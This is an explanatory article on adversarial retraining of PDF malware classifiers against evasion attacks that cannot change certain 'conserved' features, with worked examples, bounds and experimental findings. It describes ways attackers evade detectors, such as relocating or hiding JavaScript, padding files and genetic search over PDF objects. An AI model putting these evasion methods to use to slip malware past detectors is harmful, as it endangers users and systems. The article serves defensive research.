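# Adversarial retraining against evasion attacks that cannot change certain features

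## Classifiers, features and evasion attacks

Adversarial retraining hardens a machine-learning classifier against people who try to fool it. The defender attacks the current classifier, adds the inputs that evaded it to the training data with their true labels, retrains, and repeats. In one variant, the simulated attacker cannot change certain features of the input, because changing them would break the malicious content the attacker wants to get past the classifier. The study that introduced this variant used malicious PDF files, a convenient test case because researchers had already published several detectors and several ways to evade them.

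### From a file to a label

A malware detector is a function that takes a file and labels it benign or malicious. Most learning algorithms work only on numbers, so someone has to write feature extractors, small programs that each compute one number from the file. One extractor might return the file's size, and another might return 1 if the file contains JavaScript and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting row of numbers is the feature vector, x. The classifier uses only x, so two files with the same vector get the same label even if they differ in other ways.

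*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) represents feature extraction as a mapping φ from the problem space, the set of real objects such as files or apps, to the feature space, the set of vectors. A file z has the feature vector x = φ(z).

A classifier is trained by giving a learning algorithm thousands of vectors with known labels, from which it finds a function that makes few mistakes on them. This works as long as new files resemble the training files. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) points out that in security they often don't, because attackers write new malware in response to the classifier.

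Most classifiers compute a score before they settle on a label. The label then depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. In a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, the score is the share of trees that output "malicious", and the usual threshold is 0.5. A support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary between the two classes, and its score is a signed distance from that boundary, with positive meaning malicious and the threshold at zero. The PDF detectors described below all use an SVM with this score:

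f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ, where k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

The xᵢ are training files that the algorithm keeps as reference points, and the yᵢ are their labels (+1 for malicious, −1 for benign). Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. Each reference file moves the score toward its own label, and this effect shrinks with distance. If all features are 0 or 1, the squared distance is the number of features on which two files differ. With γ = 0.0025, a setting that two of the PDF detectors use, a reference file has about 78% of its full effect on a file that differs from it in 100 features, and about 8% at 1,000. An attacker who can make a malicious file share enough features with benign ones will therefore bring its score below zero, even if those features have nothing to do with the malware.

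### False alarms and missed malware

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

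For malware detection, only the part of that curve with very low false positive rates (FPRs) is useful. Benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than real ones. Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, tested their detector, PDFRate, on 100,000 PDFs, most of them from about six days of traffic on a university network. Only 297 were malicious. An FPR of 0.2%, the upper bound they report, would produce about 200 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 297 would be wrong in about two of every five alerts. At 1%, there would be more than three false alarms for every real one. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) states that detectors in production need an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

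The AUC is a poor measure of performance at very low FPRs. A detector that catches no malware until its FPR reaches 0.5%, and all of it from there on, has an AUC of 0.995, but no antivirus company could ship it. This matters for judging any defence, because retraining can seriously reduce detection at very low FPRs while barely changing the AUC.

### Evasion attacks, on files and on vectors

An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it but the input still serves the attacker's purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes this from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

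*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses e for the attacker's original malicious file and e′ for the modified version. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels φ(e′) benign and e′ still does its harm. An attack that produces such a working file is called a realizable attack.

The second condition is the hard one to check, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. Researchers rely on testing instead, usually by running the original and the variant and comparing what they do. Pierazzi and colleagues add that the changed object should look plausible to a human analyst and survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of dead code, both of which a serious attacker would care about.

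A feature-space attack edits the feature vector x directly until the classifier returns "benign". It produces no file that can be run to check whether the malware still works, so the model usually substitutes a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new vectors. This assumes that small changes leave the malware working and large ones do not. Tong and colleagues question this assumption because an attacker can pad malware with instructions that do nothing, which may move the vector a long way without affecting the harm. Removing a single JavaScript tag, on the other hand, hardly moves the vector but can stop the malware from working.

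An attacker must also turn the modified feature vector back into a file. With images, the attacker can trace the classifier's gradient (the direction in which the score falls fastest) back to individual pixels. The feature mapping for software usually allows neither this nor a direct inversion, and many vectors correspond to no file. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) gives an example from PDFRate, which has a feature for the number of lower-case letters in the author's name. Adding a few letters also changes the feature for the name's length. It changes the file size too, and with it the features that record where certain form objects sit in the file. A feature-space attack can change the letter count alone, but someone editing a real PDF generally can't.

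Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know which features the detector uses but not its parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst case for testing. Whether a black-box attacker receives scores or only labels makes a large difference. With scores, the attacker can tell that a change helped even if the file is still classified as malicious, and can build on that change.

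### Four PDF detectors and one attack

A PDF file is a collection of objects, including numbers, strings, arrays and dictionaries. A dictionary holds named entries, and an entry can contain another object or point to one elsewhere in the file. All the objects are reached from a root dictionary, the catalog. In a simple PDF, the catalog might have a Pages entry, which leads to the list of pages and their Count, and an OpenAction entry, which specifies what the PDF reader does when someone opens the file. If that action is a script, the script is in a JS entry under OpenAction. The pointers can form cycles, since each page refers back to the list that contains it, but a program can produce a tree by visiting the objects level by level and skipping those it has already visited. The names along a branch, read from the root, form a structural path, such as /Pages/Count or /OpenAction/JS.

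SL2013, named for its authors' initials and the year, uses these paths as features, each set to 1 if the path occurs in the file and 0 if it doesn't. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov found over nine million different paths in a corpus of 658,763 files and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. As one would expect, /OpenAction/JS and /Names/JavaScript point toward malware. The path /Metadata points toward a benign file because malware authors tend to leave metadata out to keep their files small, though they could add it back.

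The detector is very accurate on ordinary files. In cross-validation, it missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on 90,834 benign ones, an FPR of about 0.011%. However, the feature vector covers only 6,087 paths, so an object at any other path has no effect on the classification.

Hidost is a later version of SL2013 that merges paths with the same or similar meaning. It makes no difference to a page's resources, for example, whether the page list is nested one level deep or two, so both paths can share a feature. Tong and colleagues use its latest set of 961 features. (The names are a trap for anyone who reads the older papers. The detector that Xu and colleagues call Hidost has 6,087 paths, and is the one that Tong and colleagues call SL2013.)

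PDFRate ignores the tree. It searches the raw bytes of the file for patterns and computes features from the content and metadata, such as the number of font objects, the number of JavaScript markers, or the length of the title. The original is a random forest with 202 features, of which only 135 are documented. Tong and colleagues therefore use Mimicus, an open re-implementation with those 135 features, and choose its SVM version so that all their detectors share a learning algorithm. They run it in two forms. PDFRate-R keeps real-valued features, rescaled to a common mean and spread. PDFRate-B turns every non-zero value into 1, so a file with 300 fonts looks the same as a file with three, and file size, which is never zero, presumably carries no information.

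| Detector | What the features record | Number of features | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | presence of structural paths | 6,087 | 0 or 1 |
| Hidost | presence of merged structural paths | 961 | 0 or 1 |
| PDFRate-R | content and metadata | 135 | real numbers |
| PDFRate-B | content and metadata, zero or non-zero | 135 | 0 or 1 |

The files come from Contagio, a public malware archive. Tong and colleagues trained on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs, and measured ordinary accuracy on another 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign ones. This test set is too small to show whether a detector meets the 0.001% standard, because a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 0.02%. Huynh et al. (2026), in *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, list the larger EMBER2024 among the corpora that allow tests at very low false positive rates. It has 3.2 million samples in several formats, including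 PDF.

The attacks used 100 malicious test files, called seeds. Evasion robustness is the share of seeds for which the attack fails, and the attack success rate is the remaining share. With only 100 seeds, a measured robustness of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, even under the generous assumption that the seeds are independent. The seeds come from a pool of 500 that Xu and colleagues selected from 10,980 samples, keeping only malware that showed network activity in their test environment and that both of their target detectors caught. Each of the 500 exploits one of two old flaws in Adobe's PDF reader.

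The main test attack, EvadeML, also comes from Xu and colleagues. It is a genetic search that randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the variants with the most benign scores, and changes those again. It needs only black-box access to the scores, and it runs the variants in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that the malware still works. Xu and colleagues caution that a skilled attacker can make changes that a random search would never find, so a person may still evade a detector that withstands EvadeML.

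EvadeML is a demanding test because it can delete content from a PDF. Most earlier attacks on PDF detectors only added content, on the theory that removing anything would probably break the malware.

Nearly all the standard methods for hardening classifiers, including adversarial retraining, train against feature-space attacks because these are much faster to generate. Editing a feature vector takes a little arithmetic, whereas EvadeML, which edits PDFs, needed about a week on a desktop computer to get 500 seeds past PDFRate, and retraining requires new attacks every time the classifier changes. But real attackers edit files, and *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that for malware the two kinds of attack differ so much that only attacks on real programs give an accurate picture of the threat. A simulated attacker who edits vectors can "evade" the detector by deleting the script that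 does the damage, so the defender trains on malware that could never run. The retrained classifier may reject every such vector and still let through a working PDF made by rearranging a few objects.

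## An attack model in which some features cannot change

Tong and colleagues add one constraint to an ordinary feature-space attack so that the simulated attacker cannot delete the malicious script. The constraint's usefulness depends on whether real attackers also face it.

### The attack without the constraint

The attack starts from x_M, the feature vector of a malicious file, and searches for the vector x that minimizes

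Q(x) = f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, which is below zero for files it labels benign. The cost c(x_M, x) is the squared distance Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,i)², and λ is its weight in the attacker's objective. If all features are 0 or 1, c is the number of features that differ from the original. Each change then adds λ to the objective, so the attacker makes it only if it lowers the score by more than λ. A smaller λ therefore means a stronger attacker.

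Tong and colleagues try λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.005. Their detectors are support vector machines, which are trained to score malicious files at +1 or above and benign files at −1 or below, so crossing from one side to the other lowers the score by about 2. That drop offsets the penalty for up to 40 changes at λ = 0.05 and up to 400 at λ = 0.005. At λ = 0, the attacker could rewrite the whole vector without penalty.

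An attacker who minimizes Q keeps making changes even after crossing the decision threshold, as long as they lower Q. This imitates attacks such as EvadeML, which also try to make a file look as benign as possible. The attack fails if the search ends at a vector with a positive score.

Other models give the attacker a cost budget instead of a cost penalty. In Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, the attacker looks for the lowest-cost vector that the classifier labels benign. If that vector's cost exceeds the budget, the attacker sends the original. A budget makes the theory simpler because each vector is either within the budget or not.

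### Fixing some of the features

The restricted attack minimizes the same Q(x), subject to

xᵢ = x_M,i for every i in S

S is the set of fixed features, and all other features are free. For SL2013, the detector based on structural paths, S contains eight of the 6,087 features, among them /OpenAction/JS. (How the eight were chosen is the subject of a later section.)

The constraint limits which benign files the attacker can imitate, though the attacker can still choose among 2^6,079 vectors. A malicious file with a script under /OpenAction can now imitate only the few benign files that also have one.

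Li and Vorobeychik discuss an older cost function, Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − x_M,i|, in which the weight aᵢ measures how much feature i matters to the attacker. Preventing some features from changing amounts to letting their weights go to infinity while the other weights stay finite.

### Other limits on what an attacker can change

Fixed features are the simplest of several kinds of constraint. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on data in tables, such as loan applications and network logs. It distinguishes features that cannot change, limits on the type and range of a single feature, and relations between features. The table below breaks these down further and adds features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, which are common in security.

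| Constraint | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | xᵢ = x_M,i | date of birth |
| Add-only | xᵢ ≥ x_M,i | bytes sent by malware |
| Range | a ≤ xᵢ ≤ b | age between 0 and 120 |
| Ratio | a·xⱼ ≤ xᵢ ≤ b·xⱼ | at most 1,500 bytes per packet |
| One-hot | exactly one feature in a group is 1 | type of network connection |
| Equation | xᵢ = xⱼ·xₖ | total bytes = connections × bytes per connection |

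The equation in the last row comes from *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to explain constraints in detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers). An attacker who opens more connections must also change either the total bytes or the bytes per connection. If the defender treats bytes per connection as fixed, the other two features can still change, but only in proportion to each other.

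*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) presents an attack that respects all these kinds of constraint. It sorts related features into families, changes one representative feature in a family, and recomputes the others so that the relations still hold. In the botnet experiments, the attacker could add traffic but not remove any, since removing it might disrupt the malware. The attacker could therefore change only 432 of the 756 features. In a second experiment, on a classifier of malicious web domains, the attacker could change 31 of 89 features. Chernikova and Oprea fixed the other 58 because they judged them harder to change, but a determined attacker may still change them.

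Features are sometimes fixed for reasons unrelated to what an attacker can change. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) treats age and gender as immutable partly on ethical grounds. Those grounds may justify fixing both features in an audit of a lending model, but an applicant could still lie about their age.

Tong and colleagues require only that the fixed features don't change and that binary features stay binary. Their simulated attacker can therefore delete a structural path and keep the paths below it, which is impossible in a real PDF. Leaving out a real constraint like this is fairly harmless. It makes the simulated attacker too strong, so the defender may give up some accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can carry out. Imposing a constraint that real attackers don't face is riskier, because the retrained classifier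 may have a hole that the defender never tested.

### From the vector back to a real object

Suppose an attacker wants to change the vector x by δ, and edits the file z with some transformation T to achieve this. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, the extra changes that the attacker has to make to keep the object valid and plausible. For example, an attacker might copy a piece of a benign Android app into a malicious one to gain a single benign-looking feature. The copied code needs its parameters and the classes it refers to, and these can switch on further features. The same code can have different side effects in two different apps. The attacker generally can't compute η in advance, and it can move the score in either direction.

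Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when a real attack exists. Let Ω be the set of constraints that real objects impose on changes to the vector.

- **Necessary condition:** a real attack exists only if some change δ that satisfies Ω makes the classifier give the wrong label.
- **Sufficient condition:** a real attack does exist if, in addition, the attacker can turn every δ that satisfies Ω into a valid object with exactly the features x + δ.

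Images come close to meeting the sufficient condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software usually doesn't meet it. If an attacker can set only some of the features separately, they can limit the search to those features and avoid side effects.

The necessary condition implies that if no permitted change to the vector evades the classifier, no real file does either. This would justify training against vectors, but only if Ω permits everything real attackers can do, including side effects. The argument therefore fails if an attacker can change even one feature in S. The defender also has to show that no permitted change works, and retraining stops when a search fails to find one, which is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

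### What a defender gains

Suppose an attacker knows the classifier and modifies only malicious items. The attacker cannot change the fixed features but can set every other feature to any value without penalty. How well can the best possible classifier do?

Group all vectors by s, the values of their fixed features. A malicious item can move to any vector in its own group but can't leave the group. If the classifier labels even one vector in the group benign, all the malware in that group can move there. The defender therefore has to flag everything in the group or lose all of its malware. In the first case, the errors are the benign items in the group, which all become false alarms. In the second, the defender might as well flag nothing, and the errors are the malicious items. Choosing the smaller error in each group gives

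lowest worst-case error = Σₛ min(P(benign, s), P(malicious, s))

This is also the lowest error that any classifier could reach on unattacked data using only the fixed features. The free features do not help the classifier against such an attacker, however informative they are on ordinary files.

The PDF data provide a simple example with one fixed feature, whether the file contains JavaScript. In the test set of Tong and colleagues, 4% of benign files and 86% of malicious files do. (The 4% seems typical, since the share was 3% among 5,000 benign PDFs collected through web searches.) If half of all files are malicious, the calculation is as follows:

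| Group | P(benign, s) | P(malicious, s) | Best choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.02 | 0.43 | flag everything | 0.02 |
| No JavaScript | 0.48 | 0.07 | flag nothing | 0.07 |

With one reliable fixed feature, the total error is 0.09. If an unlimited attacker could change every feature, all files would fall into one group, and the error would be 0.50, the same as guessing at random.

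This result is a special case of a theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They pair benign items with malicious ones so that the attacker can make the two items identical in as many pairs as possible. If C is the fraction of pairs where the attacker can't do this, and the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. In the PDF example, the attacker can make the items identical in 18% of pairs (4% with JavaScript and 14% without), so C = 0.82 and the error is again 0.09. The theorem also lets the attacker change benign items, which makes no difference here.

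The assumption that half of all files are malicious makes the result look too good. In Smutz and Stavrou's network traffic, the share was about 0.3%. At that rate, and with the same shares of JavaScript, about 4% of all files would be benign and contain JavaScript, and only 0.26% would be malicious and contain it. Flagging nothing would then produce the fewest errors. Flagging the JavaScript files makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true, but a 4% false positive rate is still 40 times the 0.1% limit for detectors in production. No threshold can fix this, because the defender has to flag all the JavaScript files or none of them.

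More fixed features can lower the minimum error by splitting the files into smaller groups, and they can never raise it. Tong and colleagues trained a detector on only the eight fixed features of SL2013. At a 4% false positive rate, it missed 11% of unattacked malware, while the JavaScript feature alone missed 14%. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the error therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.075. A feature that is hard to change still helps only if it separates the classes. /Pages, one of the eight, is almost useless to the defender because practically every PDF has a list of pages.

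Declaring more features fixed is risky because attackers may be able to change them. If attackers can hide the JavaScript, the detector that flags only JavaScript files will miss all the malware and still raise its false alarms. Its error would be 0.52, slightly worse than flagging everything.

A fixed feature can also make a robust classifier easier to find. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) discuss an artificial problem in which the first bit of every input reveals its class. The remaining bits also determine the class, but reading it from them requires a secret key. If an attacker can flip the first bit, a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can find it without the key. If the attacker can't change that bit, the problem becomes trivial. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that it is too strong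 to assume an attacker can't change a feature the defender has added for this purpose.

All this concerns the best possible classifier. One trained without considering attackers may rely heavily on the free features and do much worse. In the botnet experiments of Chernikova and Oprea, the attacker could not change 324 of the 756 features, yet the attack still succeeded on 99% of the malicious examples once it could make large enough changes. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) let the attacker control only five randomly chosen features, and the attack still worked about half the time.

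*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) is more optimistic, and argues that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images. In one experiment, enforcing the constraints restored a model's accuracy by 34%. The studies may disagree partly because the 2021 experiments created adversarial examples first and then moved them to valid inputs, which can undo some of the attack's progress. The attack in the 2020 study was designed to obey the constraints from the start. Real attackers would presumably do the same, so the 2020 results seem the better guide, and the defender still has to train the model to get the robustness that constraints make possible.

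### When changes cost something

So far the attacker could change free features without limit. If the total amount of change is limited, a malicious file can reach only part of its group. The defender can then label vectors that no malicious file can reach as benign, and the free features become useful again.

A calculation with bell curves shows how this works. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. On feature i, the two classes have averages of +μᵢ and −μᵢ. The attacker can shift feature i of any item, benign or malicious, by up to βᵢ. It follows from the results of Bhagoji and colleagues that the lowest possible error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

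√( Σᵢ max(μᵢ − βᵢ, 0)² )

A feature thus loses βᵢ of its separating power, and it becomes worthless once βᵢ reaches μᵢ. Take one fixed feature with μ = 1 and β = 0, and ten free features with μ = 0.5 each:

| How far the attacker can shift each free feature | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% |
| 0.5 or more | 15.9% |

The last figure is the error from the fixed feature alone. Between the extremes, the free features still contribute to the classification, even though each is weak.

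These bounds weight every mistake equally. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to other measures of error, such as cross-entropy, which many models are trained to minimize.

The penalty λ in the PDF attack has much the same effect as a limit on the number of changes. With λ = 0.005, the attacker can make several hundred changes but not unlimited ones, so a retrained detector can still make some use of the features the attacker can change. Whether that is safe depends on whether λ reflects how hard those changes are in practice, and padding a file takes an attacker almost no effort.

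### What makes a feature conserved

Features usually belong to S because they are conserved. Tong and colleagues define a feature as conserved if an attacker can't change it alone without destroying the malicious function. This definition is clear enough for a structural path such as /OpenAction/JS, because the script no longer runs if the path is removed, but it has several gaps.

The most serious problem is the word "unilaterally", because an attacker can change several features at once. Li and Vorobeychik use the term feature cross-substitution for replacing one feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer who writes "cash" instead of "money" changes two features without changing the message's meaning. Removing "money" on its own might ruin the sentence, so the word would pass the test for a conserved feature even though the spammer can easily do without it.

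PDFs have the same problem. A script that runs when someone opens the file can sit under /OpenAction or under /Names/JavaScript, and S for SL2013 includes paths of both kinds. Deleting the script breaks the malware, but moving it to the other location doesn't. The restricted attack can't make this move because it changes fixed features, so the defender never trains against it.

As a remedy, Li and Vorobeychik suggest merging all the features that can replace one another into a single feature that records whether any of them is present. The merged feature stays at 1 even if an attacker moves the script around. This replaces the constraint "each of these features must keep its value" with "at least one of them must be present", which is closer to what the malware needs. It works only if the merged feature covers every possible substitute, because a defender who overlooks one will again treat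 a feature as fixed when the attacker can change it.

Sometimes a feature can't be changed on its own. Deleting the /OpenAction entry of a PDF also deletes /OpenAction/JS, so a test that removes the entry doesn't show which of the two the malware needed. Tong and colleagues record such dependencies when they select S, but the definition doesn't account for them.

The definition is also more realistic for deletion than for addition. Removing a script may break the malware, but adding a second, harmless one generally won't. The constraint xᵢ = x_M,i forbids both. If attackers can add fixed features, they can move a file into a different group, possibly one that the classifier treats as benign. A defender can prevent evasion by addition by using a classifier whose score never falls when a feature is added, such as the monotone classifiers described later.

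Finally, the definition is clear only for binary features. PDFRate-R counts the JavaScript markers in a file. Raising the count from three to four probably leaves the attack working, and lowering it to zero probably breaks it, but lowering it to two could do either, depending on which script carries out the attack. A lower limit would describe this better than a fixed value, and the right limit would differ from file to file. Tong and colleagues leave the real-valued case to future work and suggest that it may be inherently harder, so they never test the restricted attack on PDFRate-R. PDFRate-B doesn't have this problem, because its binary feature stays at 1 when an attacker removes two of three scripts.

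## How retraining against a restricted attacker works

The defender runs the restricted attack on the current classifier to find its weak points, then repairs them by training on the evasions the attack produced. The retrained classifier has weak points of its own, so the defender has to attack it again.

### The loop

Tong and colleagues take their procedure from Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*. It has four steps:

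1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Attack every malicious item in the training data, always starting from the item's original vector.
3. Add any evasions that are not yet in the training data, with the label "malicious".
4. Train again on the enlarged data and go back to step 2. Stop when the attack finds no new evasion, or after a set number of rounds.

Evasions from earlier rounds stay in the data, so the classifier in round ten is also trained on everything the attack found in the previous nine. The loop doesn't alter the learning algorithm, which can be an SVM, a random forest or anything else. The attack can be replaced just as easily. For example, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, used a model of how human volunteers had edited spam to get it past a filter. Fixed-feature retraining is the same loop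 with the restricted attack in step 2.

With binary features, the retraining loop must end because there are only finitely many vectors to add. With 2^6,087 possible vectors, that limit is too large to be useful, but in practice Li and colleagues needed only 5 to 20 rounds.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) examined how much repetition matters by comparing a single round of retraining with the full loop on three families of Windows malware. The attack, MAB-malware, edits real programs and learns which edits tend to evade detection.

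| Malware family | Attack success before retraining | After one round | After the full loop | New evasions in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 96% | 6% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77% | 45% | 2% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

For DCRat, the attack found 155 new evasions three times in a row and then none. A defender who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that retraining doesn't work. However, the test sets held only about 50 malicious files per family, and the test used the same attack as training, so the zeros are weak evidence about other attacks.

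An attacker may also stop finding new evasions because its search is too weak. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) hardened Android malware detectors over 15 rounds, using reinforcement learning to train a new attacker each round. When every attacker got the same amount of training, the number of new evasions collapsed after five rounds. When the amount of training doubled every five rounds, the attackers kept finding evasions to the end. A defender who kept the amount of training fixed could easily have mistaken the collapse for robustness.

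### Searching for an evasion

For each malicious file, step 2 looks for the vector that minimizes the attacker's objective Q, which is the classifier's score plus the cost of the changes. There are too many vectors to try them all, so Tong and colleagues use a local search called coordinate greedy. It starts from the malicious vector, flips a free feature chosen at random, and keeps the flip if Q falls. It repeats this until no single flip lowers Q. To restrict the attacker, the defender only has to exclude fixed features from the search.

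For a linear classifier and a fixed penalty per change, this search finds the best possible attack, because each feature adds its own separate amount to the score. It can miss the best attack on an SVM with the kernel described earlier. Suppose two features lower the score by 1 if both change but do nothing separately, and each change adds a penalty of 0.1. Changing either feature alone then makes the attack worse by 0.1, so the search never finds the pair. Running the search again from several random starting points helps, because some of them will already have both features changed. The features that the attacker cannot change must keep their original values in these starting points too. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the chance of missing the best attack fell quickly as they added restarts, though they warn that in general the number needed can be exponentially large.

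Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient instead of trying features one by one. Tong and colleagues avoid gradients because most of their features are binary. The SVM score has a gradient, but it describes how the score responds to tiny changes, and a binary feature can only switch between 0 and 1.

The difference can be serious. Let aᵢ be what reference file i currently contributes to the score, positive for malicious reference files and negative for benign ones. If the attacker switches feature j from 0 to 1, the vector moves closer to the reference files that have the feature and further from those that lack it. For small γ, the score therefore changes by about

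γ × (sum of aᵢ over files with feature j − sum of aᵢ over files without it)

The gradient at 0 gives a different answer:

2γ × (sum of aᵢ over files with feature j)

The files without the feature contribute nothing to the gradient, because the squared distance to them is flat at that point. Suppose the benign files with the feature contribute −1 to the score in total, those without it contribute −3, and no malicious file is close enough to matter. According to the gradient, adding the feature will lower the score by 2γ, but it actually raises the score by 2γ. An attacker who followed the gradient would therefore make the file look more malicious.

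Gradient attacks also produce fractional values, such as a file that contains 0.7 of a JavaScript path. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes two ways to round them. One sets everything from 0.5 upwards to 1, and the other rounds at random, so that 0.7 becomes 1 70% of the time. Either can undo some of the attack's progress. It may be better to use the gradient only to choose which feature to flip next, and then switch that feature fully between 0 and 1. An earlier attack on Android detectors does this, and Tong and colleagues think it probably needs fewer steps than choosing features at random, as they do. Because they run their own search until it can't improve further, the difference for them is mostly speed.

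### A worked example with three features

Take a detector with three binary features: J is 1 if the file contains JavaScript, A is 1 if the author's name is missing, and F is 1 if the file has embedded fonts. Its score is

f = J + 1.5A − 1.5F − 0.5

and it flags a file if the score is positive. The malware has a script, no author and no embedded fonts, which makes its vector (1, 1, 0) and its score 2. Each change costs the attacker λ = 0.1.

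An attacker who can change everything might begin by adding an author, which lowers Q from 2 to 0.6. Embedding fonts lowers it to −0.8, and deleting the script lowers it to −1.7. The search stops at (0, 0, 1), a file with an author, fonts and no script. A typical benign PDF has the same vector, so the defender's training data now contains that vector under both labels, and no classifier can get both right. The retrained classifier will either flag the vector and raise false alarms on ordinary documents, or miss the evasion.

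The loop may even stop at this point. If the classifier still accepts (0, 0, 1), the next attack produces the same vector again. That vector is already in the training data, so there is no new evasion to add. This meets the stopping rule, although the detector is as easy to evade as before.

Now fix J. The attacker can still add an author and fonts, but the search ends at (1, 0, 1), with a score of −1. This is an evasion too, but a much more useful one to train on, because few benign files have a script. Retraining can give

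f = 2.5J + 0.5A − 0.5F − 1

which scores the evasion at +1. A second attack makes the same two changes, since each still lowers Q, and ends at the same vector. This time the vector scores as malicious, so the attack fails and the loop ends.

| J, A, F | What the vector represents | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | the original malware | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | the restricted attacker's evasion | −1 | 1 |
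| 0, 0, 1 | a typical benign file | −2 | −1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | malware with no script, or a hidden one | 1 | −0.5 |

Retraining has moved weight from the features the attacker can change to the one they can't. A and F no longer affect any decision, so the new detector flags a file exactly when it contains JavaScript, which is the rule whose errors were worked out in the previous section. A detector with thousands of features can more easily keep using some that the attacker can change, but retraining still tends to shift weight away from them.

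Fixing J does not help with malware that contains no JavaScript and exploits a flaw in some other way, as the last row of the table shows. For such a file J is fixed at 0, so the restricted attacker can still reach (0, 0, 1), and the defender again has one vector labeled both malicious and benign. The retrained detector misses this malware even when nobody disguises it, whereas the original detector caught the undisguised file because of its missing author.

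The other failure occurs when an attacker can hide the script from the feature extractor, so that J reads 0 although the script still runs. Hiding the script wasn't enough to evade the original detector, because the missing author kept the score at 1. It is enough to evade the retrained detector, which relies more on J, so retraining has made the one attack that the threat model ruled out easier.

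### Retraining as a game

The loop is an approximate way to solve a game in which the defender moves first. The defender publishes a classifier, and the attacker studies it and replies with the best evasion available. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. If w stands for the classifier's parameters and O(w, x) for the attacker's reply when the original vector is x, the defender wants to minimize

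L(w) = Σ loss(xᵢ, benign) + Σ loss(O(w, xᵢ), malicious)

where the first sum runs over the benign items and the second over the malicious ones. Li and Vorobeychik also add a term that penalizes large weights. Ordinary training minimizes the same expression with xᵢ in place of O(w, xᵢ). The attacker's reply makes the problem much harder, because every adjustment to w can change all the attacks.

Li and Vorobeychik also give an exact method, which solves the game as one large optimization problem but works only for linear classifiers and a few dozen features. On a spam dataset with 30 features, Li and colleagues found that retraining did nearly as well in much less time, and it also worked with 2,000 features.

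The usual way to harden neural networks is min-max adversarial training, which solves a closely related problem:

minimize over w the average of [ the maximum of loss(x′, y) over all x′ in Δ(x) ]

Δ(x) is the set of vectors that the attacker can reach from x. If some features are fixed, Δ(x) excludes every vector in which any of them differs from its value in x. In this version the attacker only tries to maximize the defender's loss, whereas the attacker in the Stackelberg game also considers the cost of the changes.

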